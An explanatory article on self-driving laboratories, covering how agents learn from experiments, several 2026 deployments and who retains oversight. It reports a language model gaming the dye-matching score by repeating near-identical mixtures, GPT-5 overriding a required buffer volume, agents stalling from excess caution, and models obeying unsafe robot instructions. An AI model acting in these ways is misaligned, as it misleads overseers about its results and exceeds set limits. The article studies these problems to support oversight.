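# Oversight of autonomous laboratories that learn from their own experiments

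## What is a closed-loop autonomous laboratory, and how does it learn from experiments?

In a closed-loop autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists use such laboratories to tune reactions and materials, and biologists use them to search among genes, proteins and drug candidates. The main reason to build one is the large number of possible experiments. For example, in *AlphaFlow*, Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023) grew shells on semiconductor nanoparticles by adding liquids one after another. Choosing among four liquids for each of twenty additions gives more than a trillion possible sequences.

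The closed loop is a repeating cycle of designing an experiment, running it, measuring the results and redesigning the experiment. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that run it: automated instruments, an AI component that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the work and manages the data. Researchers call the AI component an agent, meaning software that chooses actions to reach a goal. Today an agent often runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

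### One cycle, with food colouring

Matching a colour is a common harmless exercise in this field. Ginsburg, Ozgulbas and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, chose it as a test case because it already contains the common ingredients of automated discovery: someone or something has to propose an experiment, make a sample and analyse it. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a version from commercial equipment. A pipetting robot works next to reservoirs of water and of red, yellow and blue grocery-store food colouring. A plate reader shines light through a plate of 96 small wells and records how much light each well absorbs. The target is three numbers, the absorbance of a reference mixture at wavelengths of 400, 600 and 700 nanometres. One cycle goes like this:

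1. The agent chooses a recipe: volumes of the four liquids that add up to 250 microlitres.
2. A program turns the recipe into robot commands. Yoshikawa and Tamura (2026), in *NIMO Controller*, print such a list for a similar robot: go to the red well, draw up the chosen volume, go to the mixing well, dispense, then do the same for blue and yellow.
3. The robot picks up a fresh pipette tip, fills one well, and mixes by drawing the liquid up and pushing it out again.
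4. The plate reader measures the well.
5. The software compares the readings with the target and computes a score.
6. The agent receives the result and chooses the next recipe.

If x is the four volumes, S(x) is the three absorbances that the reader returns, and y is the target, the task is to find the x that minimizes the distance ‖S(x) − y‖, with no negative volumes and a total of 250. For example, if the target is (0.80, 0.50, 0.10) and a mixture reads (0.90, 0.45, 0.12), the errors are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02. Their squares average 0.0043, so the score is −0.0043. Because of the minus sign, smaller errors give higher scores, and a perfect match scores zero.

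That score is the reward, the number an agent is set up to increase. It is based on a reading from an assay, which is any procedure that measures a property of a sample. In a biology laboratory, the assay might measure how much protein a well contains, and the reward might be protein per dollar.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, describe the loop in general form. At cycle t, the agent has a history of everything tried and measured so far, picks an action from the set of feasible experiments, and receives an observation. In the dye task, the action is the four volumes and the observation is the three absorbances. The state is the actual physical condition of the laboratory, including what every well contains, how much dye is left, and whether the reader has drifted since morning. The agent receives only observations, which leave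 out parts of the state. For one of Qin and colleagues' targets, two optimisers ended on mixtures that absorbed about equally at the three measured wavelengths but were visibly different colours. Gaps like this make room for specification gaming, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to represent.

### Automation and autonomy

A robot that fills 96 wells from a list written by a person is automated, but it doesn't choose the experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts an automated system as a self-driving laboratory only when it has a feedback loop, meaning that it also selects the experiments and interprets the results.

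The difference between a closed-loop laboratory and an ordinary automated one can be a single line of a program. Yoshikawa and Tamura's published workflow repeats the same pipetting commands twelve times. In each round, a selection step chooses the volumes, at random for the first four rounds and then with a statistical optimiser. If a table of volumes replaced that step, the robot would make the same kinds of movement, but its measurements would not affect what it does next.

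Systems differ in how much they let the agent decide. The agent in the dye testbed chooses volumes but not how the robot moves. AlphaFlow chooses the order in which liquids enter the reactor. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, let an agent at Google write and revise the protocols themselves, down to how far above the bottom of a well the pipette tip should stop. This difference matters more to whoever supervises the laboratory than the system's label does, because a person can work out beforehand every recipe that four volumes summing to 250 microlitres allow, but not every protocol an agent might write. Yoshikawa and Tamura keep their workflow language small for this reason, so that a workflow written by an agent can call only operations that the laboratory has already provided. A user can inspect and edit the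 workflow before it runs. When the agent calls tools directly, the user approves or rejects each call, unless someone has switched on automatic approval.

### Three ways of learning from a result

**Bayesian optimisation** is the most widely adopted method, according to Lee and colleagues. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of any untried recipe and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and a fixed formula combines the two into a priority. One common formula adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. Suppose recipe A has a predicted score of −0.010 with an uncertainty of 0.001, and recipe B has −0.015 with an uncertainty of 0.005. With a multiplier of two, A's priority is −0.008 and B's is −0.005. The laboratory tries B, despite its lower predicted score, because B might turn out much better and because its result would add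 more information to the model.

In the dye testbed, the optimiser began with 12 random mixtures and chose the other 36 one at a time, refitting its model as results came in. Such a campaign leaves a table of recipes and results, a fitted model and a short list of settings. A supervisor can inspect all of these and rerun the calculations that led the software to choose one recipe over another. But the next campaign usually starts from nothing. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods for choosing genes to test because they fit a new model for every study and ignore the many related studies already finished.

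**In-context learning** adds new results to the model's prompt without changing its weights. Qin and colleagues ran the same dye task with a language model, Claude Opus 5, in one long conversation. After each well, the program appended the new readings, and the model reasoned, sometimes wrote and ran code, and proposed the next mixture. The prompt called the quantities x and y and never mentioned colour, so the model could not use what it knew about dyes. In every campaign, it first tested equal parts of the four liquids, then each liquid alone, and then fitted curves to the results. The model reached the three targets in 10, 23 and 11 cycles. Bayesian optimisation took 21 and 34 cycles for the first two and did not reach the third in 48. The result is encouraging for language models but not conclusive, because each method had only one run per target and the Bayesian runs used a quarter of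 their allotted experiments on random mixtures.

It is less clear how much language models learn from results rather than just start with good guesses. Edwards and colleagues replayed old gene-testing studies and hid the outcomes of earlier rounds from the models. Every language model they tested did worse without the outcomes, so the models do use them, but the gain was limited. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, replayed 36 sets of protein measurements, with 96 new measurements per round. They could not detect that repeated feedback beat a single recommendation made at the start, but their data do not show that the two are equal either.

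A conversation doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so anything that carries over has to be stored outside the model. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case memory in which each entry records the situation, the procedure and the measured outcome, including failures. The agent retrieves the most similar cases when it plans, and Bayesian optimisation picks the numerical settings. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that turns records of past runs into reusable guidance on skills, strategy and safety.

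Delley and colleagues had their agent write down general lessons for its successor. The agent had to work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures from overhead camera images. A separate plate reader graded the answers, but the agent never saw the scores. The first agent's error grew from 247 to 307 over four rounds. Among other things, it had added concentrated dye that saturated the camera, and it noted the limits to stay within. Its successor read the notes and finished with an error of 58. In another pair of runs, each agent had to commit its whole experiment in one round, and the successor's error was 162, compared with 142 for the first agent, despite the notes. Written lessons seem to help when there is time to act on them, though two pairs of runs are limited evidence.

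Notes of this kind are the easiest thing for a supervisor to check because they are in plain language, and the supervisor can delete a bad one. Qin and colleagues also saved the model's stated reasoning for each choice, which is useful too. They report that the model attributed the remaining error to noise, then repeated near-identical mixtures so that a lucky reading might improve its score. But stated reasoning is also model output and may omit what actually drove a choice, so the list of mixtures and readings is more reliable evidence.

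**Reinforcement learning** changes the model so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. AlphaFlow did this on a real reactor, using a 10-microlitre droplet. Volk and colleagues defined the state as the last four liquids added, the action as the next liquid, and the reward as a formula based on the light that the nanoparticles absorbed and emitted. A set of neural networks predicted the reward for each possible addition, and the system retrained them as new results arrived. The system then simulated sequences several additions ahead and chose the first step of a promising one. Looking ahead was necessary because some additions have no visible effect at first but determine whether the experiment fails two or three steps later.

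AlphaFlow's training data came from one reactor. Edwards and colleagues, at the biotechnology company Genentech, trained a model called AssayFormer on 1,349 past CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to see which ones affect a cell trait. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on replayed campaigns, which rewarded the model only for finds beyond those it would have made without seeing any results. The aim was to teach the model to react to evidence in general, and it gained more from feedback on new screens than any of the language models it was compared with. Lila, a company that is training a scientific reasoning model, advertises a laboratory network that supplies "real-world training rewards", which would apply the same idea to live experiments.

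This kind of learning persists by default and is the hardest to interpret. AssayFormer's experience is stored in about 4.4 million numerical weights, and no single weight can be read as a lesson. A supervisor can read the reward formula and the training data, and can probe the model from outside. Edwards and colleagues probed it by telling it that one extra gene had been a hit and recording how strongly it then favored other genes. Such probes show only how the model behaves in the cases someone thought to test.

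### From Adam to language models

King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues, in 1990, with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly. Adam, the Robot Scientist that King's group described in papers of 2004 and 2009, was the first to run the whole cycle and find something new. It studied the genetics of baker's yeast. Adam held background knowledge and rival hypotheses in formal logic, picked experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, ran them with laboratory robots, and revised the probability it assigned to each hypothesis. Its successor Eve, described in 2015, screened compounds for early drug discovery, with more emphasis on searching efficiently for good candidates. King traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve, though he built both machines and another historian might spread the credit more widely. Adam was designed to find out which explanation was true,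 whereas most current systems, like the dye robot, are designed to increase a measured value.

Chen, Lu and colleagues divide the field's history into three eras: automation and statistical design from the 1940s to 2009, specialised robotic platforms from 2009 to 2022, and language models since. Coscientist, published in 2023, used GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and control the hardware. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it and Ginkgo Bioworks had connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory whose customers submit experiments remotely. They used it for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein without living cells. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system designed and ran experiments, interpreted the results and generated new hypotheses, and it cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the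 previous best.

### What a physical experiment changes

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where people can often evaluate an idea without a physical experiment. Physical experiments take time and materials. The dye robot took 16 to 19 seconds on average to choose a mixture, then about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. Each attempt also used a well, a pipette tip and a quarter of a millilitre of liquid.

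Unlike an edit to a computer file, a chemical step often can't be undone. When Volk and colleagues tried every possible order of the first three additions, 45% of the orders left the experiment unable to continue, for example because the nanoparticles had moved into the wrong liquid. The system discarded the droplet and started another, losing only 10 microlitres of liquid. With a more dangerous material, a failed trial may itself cause an accident, so researchers study safe exploration, which means learning by trial while avoiding actions that cause unacceptable harm.

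The agent also has to work out what happened in each experiment, and it relies on pipettes, plates and detectors to do so. King argues that science suits AI because "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world is not trying to deceive anyone. That seems right, but equipment can still produce misleading results. When Delley and colleagues asked an agent to halve the concentration of dyes at each step across a plate, most concentrations fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching video from the side found that dense dye was settling at the bottom of the wells and that some tips were pressing against the floor. In a later run, one of eight pipette channels appeared to deliver about 28% too little. That channel was the accurate one, because the other seven tips carried a film of concentrated dye from an earlier step. Repeating the measurement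 would have reproduced the error. The agent found the cause by changing which channel stayed dry and seeing the apparent fault move with it.

Sometimes the hidden variable is the age of a starting material. AlphaFlow's recipe kept the nanoparticle shells growing for six rounds, while growth under the conventional recipe stopped after three. Volk and colleagues had used a nanoparticle solution that they diluted and kept for weeks. With a solution less than two days old, growth didn't stall under either recipe.

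## Which laboratories work this way, and what do people still decide?

People decided how long to keep AlphaFlow's nanoparticle solution, and other self-driving laboratories depend on their staff in similar ways. Even when software chooses thousands of experiments, people pick the problem, stock the reagents and decide whether to believe the answer. How much else they do varies a lot, so a supervisor can't tell from the word "autonomous" which decisions are still made by people.

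Five deployments show the range of work these laboratories do. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed protein-making mixtures for Ginkgo Bioworks' robots, and GPT-5.4 later worked on a drug-chemistry reaction with the company Molecule.one. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that set up the equipment as well as planning the experiment. The other two systems ran X-ray instruments at American national laboratories. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Northeastern University, 2026) describes one at SLAC in California, and *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, at Brookhaven in New York.

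| Deployment | Sets the goal | Designs experiments | Writes robot protocols | Loads materials | Judges results | Can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Staff of both companies | GPT-5, within fixed rules | Ginkgo staff | Ginkgo staff | GPT-5 after each round; staff retested the best recipes | Unclear; six staff monitored remotely |
| GPT-5.4 at Molecule.one | People, who also chose among the model's proposals | GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one's software, with corrections by chemists | Molecule.one's software | Chemists helped prepare reagents and supplies | The software, then chemists by hand | Chemists, who controlled the equipment |
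| Self-Building Labs, quantum-dot run | Researchers | The agent; an operator approved the plan | The agent | People prepared the solutions; robots moved the plate | Unclear; no second round | An operator, at any time; force sensors also trigger stops |
| AI X-ray scientist | Researchers | The agent, from broad guidance | The agent, using existing tools | Unclear | The agent, during alignment | Unclear |
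| Agent team at Brookhaven | One scientist, who changed the goal along the way | Statistical software that an agent set up | Agents, using existing instrument code | Unclear | Agents and the scientist | Unclear; the scientist could instruct any agent |

The last column matters most in an emergency but is the hardest to fill in, because published accounts tend to give a lot of detail about who designed an experiment and little about who could halt it.

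### GPT-5 and the protein recipe

The OpenAI and Ginkgo study is the largest of the five and the easiest to analyze, because the team published counts for every round. Cell-free protein synthesis mixes cell lysate (the contents of broken-open cells) with a DNA template for the protein and many salts, sugars, amino acids and energy sources. The test protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein, an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much of it a well contains.

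Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that the two companies brainstormed several problems before choosing this one, and that people set the objective and the limits in advance. The objective was to minimise dollars per gram of protein, which is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The best published recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre, or about $698 per gram.

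GPT-5 designed one plate at a time. Each plate had 384 wells, of which 312 tested 78 recipes with four copies of each. Another 48 wells held calibration samples, mostly known amounts of the purified protein, and the remaining 24 were available for controls. Each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres and usually incubated for 20 hours. The model could choose which reagents from a list to add and how much of each, but it could not write instructions for the robots. Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, they did this to keep the model exploring recipes rather than debugging machinery.

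Before GPT-5's designs reached the robots, a validation program checked the plate layout, the controls, the number of copies, and whether each reagent was available in a permitted volume. The program was built with Pydantic, a software library that checks whether data follow stated rules. Because some designs failed these checks, the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed.

The six rounds took six months. People changed something in almost every one:

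| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated stock solutions so that the robots dispensed them more accurately |
| Step 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Started buying extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| Step 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Made some of those reagents available; afterwards changed the DNA template and the lysate preparation |
| Step 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 web access, a computer, analysis software, Jewett's recipe and fuller laboratory records |
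| Step 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept a similar approach |
| Step 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

The six rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 recipes, although the paper gives the recipe total as 29,527. For the whole six months, the team reports more than 580 plates, 36,000 recipes and almost 150,000 data points. The paper's main text does not itemise the extra hundred or so plates, so the figures for the six rounds, including the error count below, apply only to the 480.

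Some of the changes began when the model identified a problem or an opportunity, and people then decided what to do about it and did the physical work. In Step 0, GPT-5 designed recipes without any earlier results, and in its notebook entries it flagged that copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some stock solutions and replaced ingredients that tended to come out of solution, and the typical variation on a plate fell to 17%. GPT-5 also repeatedly requested reagents that the laboratory didn't have. The team had it rank its requests, then bought what was commercially available.

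The team also changed how it chose which valid designs to run. In Steps 0 to 2, a second language model, told to act as a principal investigator, criticised and scored each design. In Steps 3 and 4, the team picked valid designs at random. Costs kept falling under random selection, and the best recipes included both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so there was no clear evidence that the AI reviewer improved the selection.

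### How much of the 40% came from the model?

The best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the benchmark, and yielded 27% more protein. Performance improved most in Step 3, when GPT-5 got access to the web, analysis tools, better data and the benchmark recipe, just after staff had improved the DNA template and lysate. Because these changes came together, the results can't show how much each one contributed. Buntz reports that Jewett called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his published work had helped the model.

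Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 contributed more than a good literature search would have. Before it had seen Jewett's recipe, it proposed replacing nucleoside triphosphates, an expensive group of ingredients, with cheaper monophosphates, a substitution that was central to Jewett's own saving. The model also chose nicotinamide, another ingredient of the benchmark recipe, which ended up in all six top recipes.

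Part of the cost saving also seems to come from a setting in the staff's protocol, not from the recipe that GPT-5 chose. At 3.04 grams per litre, $422 per gram works out at about $1,283 per litre, so the mixture itself became roughly 23% cheaper. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the benchmark's cost. Lysate fell from 30% in the benchmark to 25% in the new recipe, and DNA fell from 8.7 nanomolar to 5. But the study's methods give those lower amounts as the standard for every reaction unless otherwise noted, and the robots dispensed the same volumes of lysate and DNA solution into every well.

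The headline $422 figure also comes from retests that staff did by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. In the small wells where the robots had searched for recipes, the same recipe yielded 0.29 grams per litre, against an estimated 0.25 for the benchmark. A different recipe, at $430 per gram in tubes, yielded 0.72 in the small wells, though results varied widely between copies. When the team used one of its top recipes to make twelve other proteins, six reached levels visible on a standard gel. OpenAI lists the narrow testing, on one protein and one synthesis system, among the study's limitations. It also notes that people still had to oversee protocol improvements and reagent handling.

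The result is still impressive, but "GPT-5 cut the cost by 40%" is too simple, and a laboratory copying the setup without Ginkgo's staff should expect a smaller saving.

### Two bad plates

The team found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates. In the first, GPT-5's design called for more reagents than the wells had room for. GPT-5 tried to override the required 2 microlitres of a base buffer, and the reactions exceeded the specified 20 microlitres. The validation program had let the design through, so staff updated it to block the same error.

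In the second plate, code written by GPT-5 converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The wells ended up with glucose and ribose but none of the other reagents the model was supposed to choose, and they produced no protein.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a different account of what looks like the first plate. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told the magazine that the model tried to fit in as many new reagents as possible and set the volume of water to a negative number. In the magazine's account, Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume. According to the research paper, however, the team discovered both flawed plates after they had run.

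Both accounts could be true if the technicians noticed at the time and the people analysing the data learned of it later, but neither source says so. The difference matters for oversight because in the magazine's version a person caught an impossible design and judged it harmless enough to run, while in the paper's version no human or automatic check caught it beforehand. Either way, an invalid design reached the robots. The loss was one plate of harmless reagents, but an overfilled vessel could be much more serious in a laboratory that handles dangerous materials.

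The team treats two flawed plates in 480 as a sign that the system worked remarkably well, which is fair for the plates that ran. But the figure doesn't measure the model's own error rate, because the validation program had already removed other invalid designs, and a subtler mistake that still produced some protein could look like an ordinary poor recipe.

### Did GPT-5 learn from the experiments?

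The team writes that it produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, but the paper does not describe any update to GPT-5's weights. Instead, software returned a data file of results to the model after each round. From Step 3, the files also included raw fluorescence values, dispensing errors and actual incubation times. As described, this was in-context learning, and people also improved the materials and tools along the way.

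### Choosing proposals at Molecule.one

In the protein study, people set the limits and let the model write nearly 30,000 recipes within them, too many for anyone to review one by one. OpenAI's next laboratory project relied more on human judgement at the start. Its paper, *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), describes how GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one's software, Maria, generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists read the small group ranked highest and picked four to test.

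One of the four suggested adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that drug chemists use to join carbon and nitrogen atoms. Maria turned the proposal into detailed laboratory instructions, and its robots ran 10,080 reactions in two cycles, the second following up on the first. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists made what OpenAI calls slight corrections to the plans. The largest was to rule out a solvent because they feared it might react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison.

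Chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand at a larger scale, and 11 of them improved. This was a useful check because effects seen in very small reactions can disappear at normal scale. Of the other three proposals, the laboratory's experiments supported two and contradicted one. OpenAI calls the system "near-autonomous" and says that the chemists selected what entered the laboratory, reviewed the plans and kept control of the equipment. People can realistically review four proposals with care, but it is unclear whether this arrangement would still work if a laboratory wanted to test four hundred.

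### Self-Building Labs

Ginkgo's staff programmed the robots themselves, while Bai and colleagues gave that job to the agent. Their system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, starts from a scientific goal, photographs of the room and a list of devices. It builds a digital twin, a software model that it keeps synchronized with the physical laboratory, and uses it to plan the robots' movements. It then writes any missing control programs.

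The main demonstration was an experiment to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. Researchers set the goal, and people prepared the chemical solutions by hand in fume hoods. An operator told the agent which solutions, plates and pipette tips were available. The agent designed a screen of 48 conditions, each tested in two wells, varying the acidity and two ingredient ratios. It wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot and tested it in a simulator. It recorded a digital fingerprint of the finished file so that the equipment's software would reject any altered version. After the operator approved the plan, the pipetting robot filled the plate. A robot arm then carried the plate through 19 stages of moving, sealing and loading, and a plate reader measured the wells for eight hours.

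Bai and colleagues report which wells glowed most brightly, but they do not describe using those results to plan a second plate. By King's definition, their run was sophisticated automation, not a closed loop of chemical discovery.

The agent did use physical feedback to learn how to handle equipment. It first tried to open the drawer of a chemical analyser with a magnetic attachment, but the magnet came loose before the drawer was fully open. The agent then explored alternatives in the digital twin and switched to hooking one gripper finger behind the front panel. When a procedure worked repeatedly, the system saved it as an ordinary script that runs without the language model unless conditions arise that the script doesn't cover. Supervisors can read and test a fixed script in ways they can't with an agent that improvises each movement.

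A second test came closer to an optimisation campaign. On RoboChem-Flex, an existing chemistry platform, the agent varied the conditions of a light-driven reaction over ten runs, with experts supervising. The researchers compared seven of the runs, which scored between 0.30 and 0.36 on a measure of how much product had formed. They excluded another run because the liquid sample had broken up inside the tubing. That run had the same settings as the best one but scored 0.31, so a handling fault could apparently change the score almost as much as varying the reaction conditions did.

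People had to step in more often than "self-building" suggests. An operator supplied information about needle depth that the cameras couldn't provide. Agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, and at other times were so cautious about moving that work stalled. When agents disagreed, they went back and forth until a person stopped them. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell failure from success.

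Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents read documents and run code too quickly for a person to inspect everything as it happens. Operators can stop the whole workflow through a separate control interface, and speed limits and force sensors apply to the robot arm whatever the agent requests. The researchers argue that protections can't depend on the model refusing unsafe instructions, citing tests in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions on real robots. The agent designed, printed and installed a small vial holder, but the paper's more ambitious multi-floor laboratory building exists only as a simulation of a site still under construction.

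### Agents at X-ray beamlines

A synchrotron is a large ring in which fast electrons give off X-rays as magnets bend their path. Scientists direct the X-rays down beamlines to instruments and samples. Time on a beamline is scarce, and researchers spend much of it lining up the sample.

The AI X-ray scientist at SLAC takes over that alignment. Arun Bansil's group at Northeastern University used an off-the-shelf language model, gave it broad guidance, and connected it to the instrument's controls. The agent moved the crystal, read the detector, and worked out the crystal's orientation. When a motor that positions samples malfunctioned, the agent detected the problem, changed its approach, and in later steps used what it had learned. The group published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

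This is a real achievement, but a narrower one than the word "scientist" implies. Northeastern University describes the test as the steps of a simulated experiment at a working facility, and *AutoXRD* (2026), which compares agents of this kind, covers hardware-level beamline alignment. Bansil expects people to keep designing the experiments and interpreting the results. The university's account of the motor fault leaves open who would have decided to stop if the agent's workaround had begun to damage the equipment.

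The Brookhaven system ran longer and did more of the science. One scientist directed a team of agents built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. One agent operated the beamline, another analysed the X-ray patterns, and a third set up the statistical model that chose where on the sample to measure next. The agents left the calculations to established scientific software.

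The scientist kept changing the goal. In the first session, the system looked for the spot on a film of tiny rods that gave the strongest signal. Later it searched for the boundary of a region, and in the third session it mapped which way the rods pointed. Nobody chose the individual measurements by hand, but a person still decided what counted as an interesting result.

Luthra and colleagues saved every message between the scientist and the agents and used them to trace who had proposed, made or corrected each decision. Language models labelled the messages without seeing who had sent them, and people and models from other companies checked samples of the labels. Between 61% and 67% of messages involved interpretation or judgement rather than routine relaying. About half of all decisions drew on input from another participant, as did 59% to 68% of error corrections. A participant could be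 the scientist or an agent, so these figures don't show how often the scientist caught a mistake.

This kind of record still looks worth keeping, because a conventional instrument log shows that the beam moved but often not why. Luthra and colleagues cite earlier microscopy work in which researchers could not fully recover the reasons for decisions from instrument records. If something goes wrong, an investigator with the full transcripts can at least find out who proposed the action and who agreed to it.

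### Services, construction projects and company plans

Ginkgo now sells access to the same type of facility. On March 2, 2026, it opened Ginkgo Cloud Lab, where researchers anywhere can submit experiments from $39 per run, Scientific American reports. Customers set the goal and decide what to submit, while Ginkgo runs the equipment, so the person who knows an experiment's purpose may never meet the people responsible for the machines. Ginkgo is also due to build a laboratory with 97 robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, with funding from the US Department of Energy. It should begin operating by 2030, so there is no evidence yet about how people will supervise it.

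Published results lag well behind these ambitions. In biomedicine, the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal", according to Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Even so, Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, reports that Weil's company raised that sum in October 2026 for a planned automated laboratory in America. The laboratory would do drug chemistry that companies now outsource to China.

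Periodic Labs has the plan most relevant to the question of reward. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded the company in 2025. They want to discover a material that superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance, at high temperatures. Their first laboratory is designed around robots that mix and heat powders to make new materials. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, quotes Periodic's slogan, "nature is our RL environment" (RL is reinforcement learning). A model would propose a material, robots would make and measure it, and the measurement would be used to update the model.

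As of June 2026, Periodic had raised $300 million and reportedly had customers in the semiconductor industry, but Contrary Research found no demonstrated scientific breakthrough. Periodic's case depends on experiments giving trustworthy answers, and its investor a16z writes that once you have made a material, "you know definitively whether you were right". The field's history suggests more caution. A prominent 2023 paper from A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory, had to be corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the lab's materials were new, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Periodic's founders have explained at length what the model should learn from, but Contrary Research's profile gives no comparable account of who will approve the experiments, check the measurements before they become training data, or stop a run.

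## What happens when each result is slow, scarce and expensive?

Periodic Labs' plan to train a model on its own measurements needs a steady supply of results, but laboratories produce results slowly. According to Zitnik, feedback on biomedical ideas is sparse, delayed and noisy, and each test is costly. The noise is variation in readings between samples or between batches. Each of these four problems makes it harder to tell which action caused a result and gives a mistake more time to go unnoticed.

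### Four ways to lose track of a cause

When results arrive late, it is harder to tell what caused them. In the GPT-5 protein study, a reaction usually incubated for 20 hours, and staff changed several materials over the six months, so a rise in yield between rounds had several possible causes. Chen and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs within a single experiment, because a reward may arrive only at the end of a protocol, when any of the earlier steps could have caused a poor result. The damage from a mistake depends on how much work the laboratory starts while it waits. A laboratory that starts ten plates a day and waits three days for each result will have started about thirty plates before the first sign of a mistake.

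Having few trials makes it hard to separate causes that change together. If a recipe has ten ingredients and each can be high or low, there are 1,024 combinations, and one plate of 78 recipes covers less than 8% of them. If an agent raises five ingredients at once and the yield goes up, that result can't show which ingredient mattered. A supervisor has a similar difficulty, because learning how much results normally vary takes repeated runs. Without that baseline, the supervisor can't tell a faulty dispenser from a well that gave a bad result by chance. A rare fault may also not have occurred yet in so few runs.

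Cost affects which experiments people are willing to run. Ginkgo used 72 of the 384 wells on each plate for calibration and controls, and it tested four copies of each recipe, which meant testing a quarter as many recipes. A laboratory that needs to save money may be tempted to cut these wells first, although people need them to trace a result to its cause. High costs also discourage people from repeating an experiment that went well, so a false success can last longer than a failure. Better planning software doesn't remove this expense. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) notes that agents can automate ideas, planning and analysis, but final validation still depends on real experiments.

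An agent can at least save money by recognising a hopeless search. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language model sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. Ordinary software runs the routine cycles and returns control to the model only when the results need interpretation or the plan needs to change. In one campaign, the agent correctly inferred that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and recommended changing the formulation.

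Noise changes readings from well to well, for example because a pipette delivers slightly different volumes, while drift changes a whole batch, for example because the reader's lamp has dimmed or an enzyme has aged. If recipe A runs on Monday and recipe B runs on Thursday with fresh lysate, the lysate may explain why B did better. Extra copies of B on Thursday's plate won't settle this, because they all contain the same lysate. It helps to put a reference recipe on every plate and to spread the copies of each new recipe over several batches. Drift can also mislead a supervisor about the agent's performance, because a good batch of lysate can make the agent seem better at choosing recipes than it is, and a slowly failing reader can make it seem to have stopped finding improvements.

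### How chance picks a winner

Noise is a particular problem when a laboratory tests many designs and keeps the best. On Ginkgo's improved plates, copies of the same recipe typically varied by 17%. Averaging four copies reduces the standard error (the typical size of the average's error) to 17% divided by the square root of four, or 8.5%.

Suppose a laboratory tests four copies each of 1,000 equally good recipes, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Most of the recipes' averages will be close to the true value, but the highest of the 1,000 will be, on average, about 3.24 standard errors above it. With a standard error of 8.5%, the apparent winner will look about 28% better than average (3.24 × 8.5%), even though it is no better than the others.

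The effect grows with the size of the search. If all the recipes were equally good, the luckiest of the 78 on a single plate would lead by about 21%, and the luckiest of 36,000, roughly the number the GPT-5 study reports, by about 35%. A ranking from the search alone would therefore have been weak evidence. But GPT-5's recipes were not all equally good, and staff retested the best ones, so its saving was not necessarily luck.

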